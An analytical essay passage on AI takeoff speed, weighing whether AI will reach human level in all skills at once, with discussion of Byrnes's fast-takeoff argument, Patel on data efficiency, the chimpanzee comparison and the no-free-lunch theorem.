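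If Moravec is right, the human range should start high and be narrow in skills that evolution has refined, because even weak adults are very good at them. It should start low and be wide in skills that people acquire by study. The puzzle and science scores roughly fit this. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, while on GPQA Diamond people trained in other subjects score 22% and experts score 81%. But solving the puzzles is hardly a natural activity, so these two tests can't prove the point.

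Human limits also vary by skill. Someone who reads a book a week for fifty years gets through about 2,600 books and forgets most of what was in them. An AI model can train on far more text than that, so it passes people early in skills that depend mostly on having read a lot. It has no such advantage in judging whether a joke will offend a particular colleague.

Skills differ in how well text records them, how easily a computer can check the answers, and how much they depend on memory. Memory makes little difference to a single exam question but a lot to a game in which the tenth move depends on what happened after the third. These differences affect how well AI performs, and there is no reason to expect them to match the differences in what evolution made easy for people. It would therefore be a coincidence if AI reached human level at the same point in every skill.

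### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more general version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Of the many possible goals and environments, every creature is good at some and bad at others. People learn to speak without effort but find formal logic difficult. They can't sense electric fields in water, as some fish can, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

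Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single ranking of minds. They think that calling the human pattern of skills "human level", and placing everything else above or below it, mostly reflects what people are used to. They call the human pattern familiar intelligence and AI's pattern strange intelligence. Because AI systems differ from humans in design and history, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect these systems to combine superhuman skills with surprising failures, and never to go through a broadly humanlike stage.

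Chilson and Schwitzgebel take an example from image recognition. Researchers can make an AI classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work showing that such classifiers respond consistently to features people can't see, although critics often conclude from these mistakes that the classifier understands nothing. A strange mistake shows that a system works differently from a person, but it is weak evidence about how good the system is overall. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence that an AI will be good at anything else.

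This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will reach human level in every skill at once, but it doesn't show whether the gaps between skills will be four months or forty years. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their design differs from that of AI. That doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. A car and a horse have very different designs, but a good enough car could still beat a horse at nearly everything people want horses for. The human advantage on ARC-AGI-3 looked lasting in March 2026 but had disappeared by September.

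### Whether the gaps are closing

People who accept the argument from pretraining can reply that unevenness is temporary. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives them some support. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost". He still found its abilities uneven, which he calls jaggedness, but the jaggedness no longer consisted of simple mistakes or invented facts, so it was harder to describe.

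In one of Mollick's tests, the model chose a research question, found data and wrote an academic paper on what happened when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the research design was clever and the result, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. In another test, it recreated a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point out every one.

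These are one person's impressions of a few projects, but they show that a model's ability can vary even within one job. Designing a study and editing a paper are both parts of a researcher's work, and the model was much better at one than the other.

AI had passed experts at recalling science by 2023, but in November 2026 it was still behind people at editing and taste. Even if the remaining gaps close soon, AI will have reached human level in the skills people use on a computer over a span of at least three years, rather than in all of them at once.

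A supporter can make the weaker claim that the last gaps will close quickly, especially if progress speeds up. If time horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, a hundredfold gap would take 13 months to close instead of 27. The practical effect could also be sudden. An AI that can do nine tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, so an employer might see little change for years until AI gained the last missing skill, by which time its other skills would be far above human level.

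ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this claim, but it may be a misleading example. Its designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so the gap was unusually large at the start. The games were also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can run them with little computing power and detect immediately whether the player has won. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Taste and editing have no such automatic score, since it takes a good editor to decide which 150 of 182 pages to cut.

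## The reply that today's models are not the general learner in question

People who expect a fast takeoff can answer much of this evidence by saying language models are the wrong machines to judge by. The old picture that put the village idiot next to Einstein was about minds that learn as people do. If a language model knows far more than any person but learns badly, its slow and uneven progress is poor evidence about how a machine that learns well would develop.

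A participant in the 2025 discussion of that picture described an exchange rate between intelligence and knowledge. Both improve performance, and a huge amount of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. On this account, today's AI is moderately clever but has been taught so much that it can compete with people in many fields. Extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does, so AI has moved through the human range slowly. The difference between a fool and a genius could still be a small change in the brain.

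### A million times more text

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) compares how much experience people and models need. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million by adulthood. The best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice.

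Learning a skill after pretraining also takes a lot of human work and many attempts. According to Patel, developers need hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even one as modest as turning old documents into tidy Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would attempt it once or twice. He suspects that most recent progress has come from better data, with little improvement in how efficiently models learn from it.

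Patel answers the objection that evolution did our pretraining for us by arguing that the genome is far too small to hold the result. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, whereas the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely determined how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that each person learns the rest during their lifetime.

People also learn from sights and sounds, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But he points out that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent as everyone else.

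Perhaps models are simply too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and larger models do learn more from the same data. To see how far this could go, Patel uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between N and D, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term would vanish, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Bigger models of the same kind could not come close to closing a thousandfold or millionfold gap.

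The comparison is less fair to today's models than it looks, because people's speed at a new task depends heavily on what they already know. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple video game, which took under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the game's objects so that players couldn't recognise ladders or monsters, the game took over twenty minutes.

Models with enough background can learn quickly too. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within a session, without any change to its parameters. Patel's criticism therefore applies better to how models acquire their background than to what they can learn afterwards. But a model that loses its record of the session has to learn the game again, while a person would still remember it days later.

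### Byrnes's simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, develops this suspicion about language models into a full argument for a fast takeoff. He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for its absence with vast amounts of computing power and research.

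By his standard, a general AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, with no human help. He imagines that if people were like the AI of 2025, they could do small parts of this work, but angels would have to keep assigning the next task and holding the project together. Real people don't need angels, so some way of learning must make working independently possible.

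His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as more or less one learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. With the same brain design, humans developed farming, science, computers and rockets, though our ancestors on the savannah needed none of them. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, he says the argument also works for the brain as a whole.

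The brain is proof that a physical system can learn this way. The small genome is weaker evidence that researchers will find the method easily. It limits how long the method's description can be, but a short description can still be hard to find, just as a twenty-character password can be hard to guess.

Byrnes contrasts three views of how AI will enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to spend years adapting it. People who expect language models to become generally intelligent think other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks it won't need adapting. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can work out how. Byrnes expects copies of a single AI design to be able to do the same.

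If Byrnes is right, it matters much less that skills have different entry points. He expects such an AI to learn at least a hundred times as fast as a person, though not to know everything at first. Suppose people need ten years to become doctors and six to become lawyers. An AI a hundred times faster would need about 37 days and 22 days, so if it started both on the same day, it would finish them about two weeks apart rather than four years.

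This reply works for a skill only if the experience needed to learn it can also come faster. A cancer trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, however quickly the model learned from the results. An efficient learner might need to see fewer operations before it could perform one, but it would still need access to the operating theatre. The premise that no skill is held back by a missing ingredient would remain doubtful for medicine, even if it became much more plausible for law.

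### Why he expects no long stay at human level

Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to make it better than people at essentially everything. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, which has millions of person-years between the same two points. He guesses that the change would take at most two years of calendar time and might happen within a single training run.

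Byrnes's main reason is that he expects an AI with the simple core to work out new skills without further research. He also argues that language models get almost all their power by imitating people, so they quickly become useful but stay near the limit of existing human knowledge. A learner like the brain would start with little ability and have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Reaching human level this way is hard, but a learner that managed it should be able to go further by the same means. His example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one, which an untrained language model would never do without grammatical text to learn from.

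He also estimates that the new method could train a human-level AI from scratch on one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for the language models of 2022. This is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes. If it's wrong by a factor of a million, the rest of his timetable becomes doubtful.

The natural objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has carried a million-dollar prize for years, and its proof may be short. One of his readers added that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's thinking have only recently become affordable, at about $200,000 each,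 so few people could have tried many of them before.

Others reply that language models will reach human level in all cognitive skills first. Byrnes says they won't, whatever developers add to them, and that he won't argue for this in the essay. The essay therefore gives readers who don't already believe this no reason to, even though the rest of its argument depends on it.

Some people object that a new method would just be another kind of machine learning. He replies that methods can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same computing power. Others expect language models to discover the new method themselves. He replies that they will probably be useful tools like search engines, and that it hardly matters who discovers the method because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

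### Whether something would slow it down

Byrnes considers another objection that he associates with Paul Christiano. AI has advantages over people, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, and developers can use these advantages before AI reaches human-level intelligence. A company might get useful work from a million copies of a system that is less intelligent than a person. AI would then gain influence gradually, because these advantages would already have made up for its weaknesses by the time it reached human level.

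Byrnes replies that some ingredient would still have to be the bottleneck, and he can't think of one that would let the AI do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

His critics in the comments suggested several candidates. One thought the first version of the new method would be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain and would need a large data centre. This critic expected developers to combine it with language models to get results sooner, and thought it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card.

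AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, went from a Go rating of about 2400 to 4000 between the 15th and 40th hours of its training run, on less than three times the computing power. But comparing points within one run can make progress look too fast, because developers would choose a different program size for each budget. Allowing for this, the same critic estimated that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If computing power tripled every year, that increase would take three to five years.

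If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, those years disappear, because a company that has trained a skilled human-level system on one card can buy 300 cards the same week. So the disagreement is mostly about how much computing power is needed for the first successful version, which nobody has built yet.

Another critic argued that the brain's method probably consists of many improvements that were useful on their own, because natural selection proceeds in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find five, build something impressive, and then spend years finding the rest. Someone answered that this needn't hold for people who copy a finished design. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that worked, but anyone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes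 similarly said that an AI with parts missing wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do everything it could do.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Long before language models, people used evolution to argue that a small change could produce general intelligence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, a short time in evolution. Chimpanzees still use sticks to fish for termites, while humans have walked on the Moon. Our ancestors were never selected for their ability to design rockets, so the abilities they were selected for must have been useful for far more than their original purpose.

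Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the history of human evolution to ask how quickly intelligence becomes harder to improve. If every gain takes ten times as much work as the last, an AI that improves itself will soon stall. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By rough modern dates, each step took around two million years. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it doesn't establish that the two steps were equally large.

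Human history also fits badly with the idea that skills arrive together. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so for about 96% of our history, people had a brain capable of farming and didn't farm. Writing came thousands of years later, and spaceflight in 1961. People's general ability to learn made all of these possible, but they acquired them at very different times because each depended on earlier discoveries. Supporters can reply that an AI would start with those discoveries, because we have written them down. That's a fair answer, but it implies that much of what the AI could do would be due to the written record.

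Robin Hanson raised a related objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better tools still. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without transforming anything. Hanson concludes that most tools need both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users accumulates over time.

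If minds are like tools in this respect, most of a capable adult's ability is accumulated content, and a better way of learning would still leave most of that content to acquire. Yudkowsky answered that human brains took over the world, while Engelbart's team did not, because the brains' gains fed back more strongly into further gains. Today's models support Hanson in one way, since they have become very capable by absorbing an immense amount of content, but they don't show whether a better learner could manage with much less.

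The apparent leap from chimpanzees to people also has a simpler explanation. Evolution selected chimpanzees for finding fruit, avoiding leopards and getting on with their group, not for science or other skills that humans find generally useful. When our ancestors' circumstances began to reward planning and language, those abilities could improve quickly because there had been little selection for them before. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time and sell each improvement as soon as they have it, so their progress should be smoother than evolution's. This reply assumes that developers are aiming at the right target. If they have spent years perfecting imitation when efficient learning matters most, AI could still improve suddenly once they work on efficient learning.

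Other critics think people's great advantage is learning from each other. Young children copy even the pointless steps in an adult's actions, while chimpanzees tend to leave those steps out. A participant in the 2025 discussion took this as evidence that humans excel at copying and at understanding what others intend, more than at solving problems in general. If so, the change that set humans apart let them pass on knowledge, and inventions like farming and spaceflight took many people.

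This view makes a sudden leap in AI less likely, because language models already learn from a larger share of human culture than any person could. But copying alone can't explain where new knowledge comes from. For example, somebody had to be the first to plant a seed on purpose, and Byrnes would say that language models lack whatever enabled that person to do so.

### General over which problems

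Both sides talk about general learners, but no learner can be general in the strictest sense. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, shows that all learners do equally well on average over every possible problem. A very small case shows why. Suppose there are three questions, each with the answer 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two answers and predicts the third. There are eight possible sets of answers:

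| Answers | "Repeat the second answer" | "Give the opposite of the second answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | right | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and so is any other rule, because the first two answers always leave both possibilities open for the third. But if the third answer matches the second 90% of the time in the real world, the first rule is right 90% of the time and the other rule is right 10% of the time.

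Almost all possible problems are like random noise, and nobody needs to solve them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses compression to describe how real problems differ from these. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A thousand digits of 010101 have low complexity, because a program can repeat "01" five hundred times. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible binary strings can be shortened by even ten digits. Real data, however, are highly compressible, and the paper reports that neural networks also prefer simple patterns. Even in networks designed for image recognition, this preference is useful on tables of data. One learner can therefore be good at a very wide range of real problems without being good at all possible ones.

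Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying "We suck" about how humans play chess, since people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves as a computer does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains, like today's large AI models, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

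LeCun and three colleagues reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that what a brain could learn with unlimited time is irrelevant. They argue that people, with their limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't see the problems they can't handle. They add that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

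They are right that being able to learn something in principle is too weak a test, because a forecast about takeoff depends on what a system can learn in months or years. But their standard is stricter than the argument needs. A lawyer's employer doesn't care whether an AI can echolocate. The argument only requires that a general learner be able to reach human level in every skill people have, from an amount of experience it can realistically get.

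Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will win, because a system that spreads limited resources over more tasks has less for each one. That would follow if tasks had nothing in common, but when they share structure, learning one can help with another, as training on code helped models reason in ordinary language. So the advantage of specialising depends on how much structure tasks share, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle that for the problems people care about.

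### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet of ARC Prize defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills. In his definition, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, this efficiency depends on the range of tasks, what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. By this definition, a high score alone doesn't show how intelligent a system is.

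Suppose two systems learn to draft contracts. The first reads a million contracts and scores 90 out of 100, while the second reads only a hundred contracts and scores 80. The first has more skill, and a customer who needs a contract today should use it. But if both knew equally little at the start, the second is the better learner. If a new law makes the old contracts useless and only fifty new ones exist, the second will probably do better.

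This distinction lets Byrnes set aside the evidence from benchmarks, because most benchmarks measure skill after training and he is forecasting what happens once a machine becomes efficient at acquiring skills. It also changes what it means to reach human level in everything at once. A machine could match people at learning and still know no medicine on its first day. Employers would see it acquire each skill when someone gave it a reason to, rather than all at once as the pretraining argument describes.

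### What the defence gives up

People who make this reply can still forecast a fast takeoff, but they can no longer cite pretraining as the reason. Pretraining was attractive because it was a mechanism that anyone could see working. If they say that language models are the wrong kind of AI, they can't use those models' breadth, common factor or steady improvement as evidence for the right kind.

The remaining evidence is the human brain, the comparison with chimpanzees and a few game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. This is good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find the method or whether its abilities would be equally strong across skills. Byrnes gives a range of 5 to 25 years from 2025, and adds that nobody knows.

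Someone can doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence without expecting a fast takeoff. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis and LeCun both told audiences at Davos in January that these models are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun has called people who predict such intelligence within a year or two delusional. If important ideas are missing, researchers might find them one at a time over several decades, and each could improve some skills before others.

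Byrnes's claim about language models is the easiest to test. If a language model founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars a year without human help, he would be wrong about what these models lack. He expects the matter to become clear quite soon. A less dramatic sign would be if ordinary improvements steadily reduced the amount of data models need for each new skill, since there would then be less need to explain intelligence by a hidden core.

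Byrnes's claim about speed is harder to test because it concerns a machine that doesn't exist. It would fail if someone built an AI that learned without relying on imitation and did valuable work that language models couldn't, but then needed thousands of researchers and ten more years to surpass the best people. The idea that one learner would acquire every skill together would fail if that AI mastered physics in a week but still couldn't manage a team after years of practice. Neither test is possible until someone builds such a machine, which Byrnes estimates could take until 2050.
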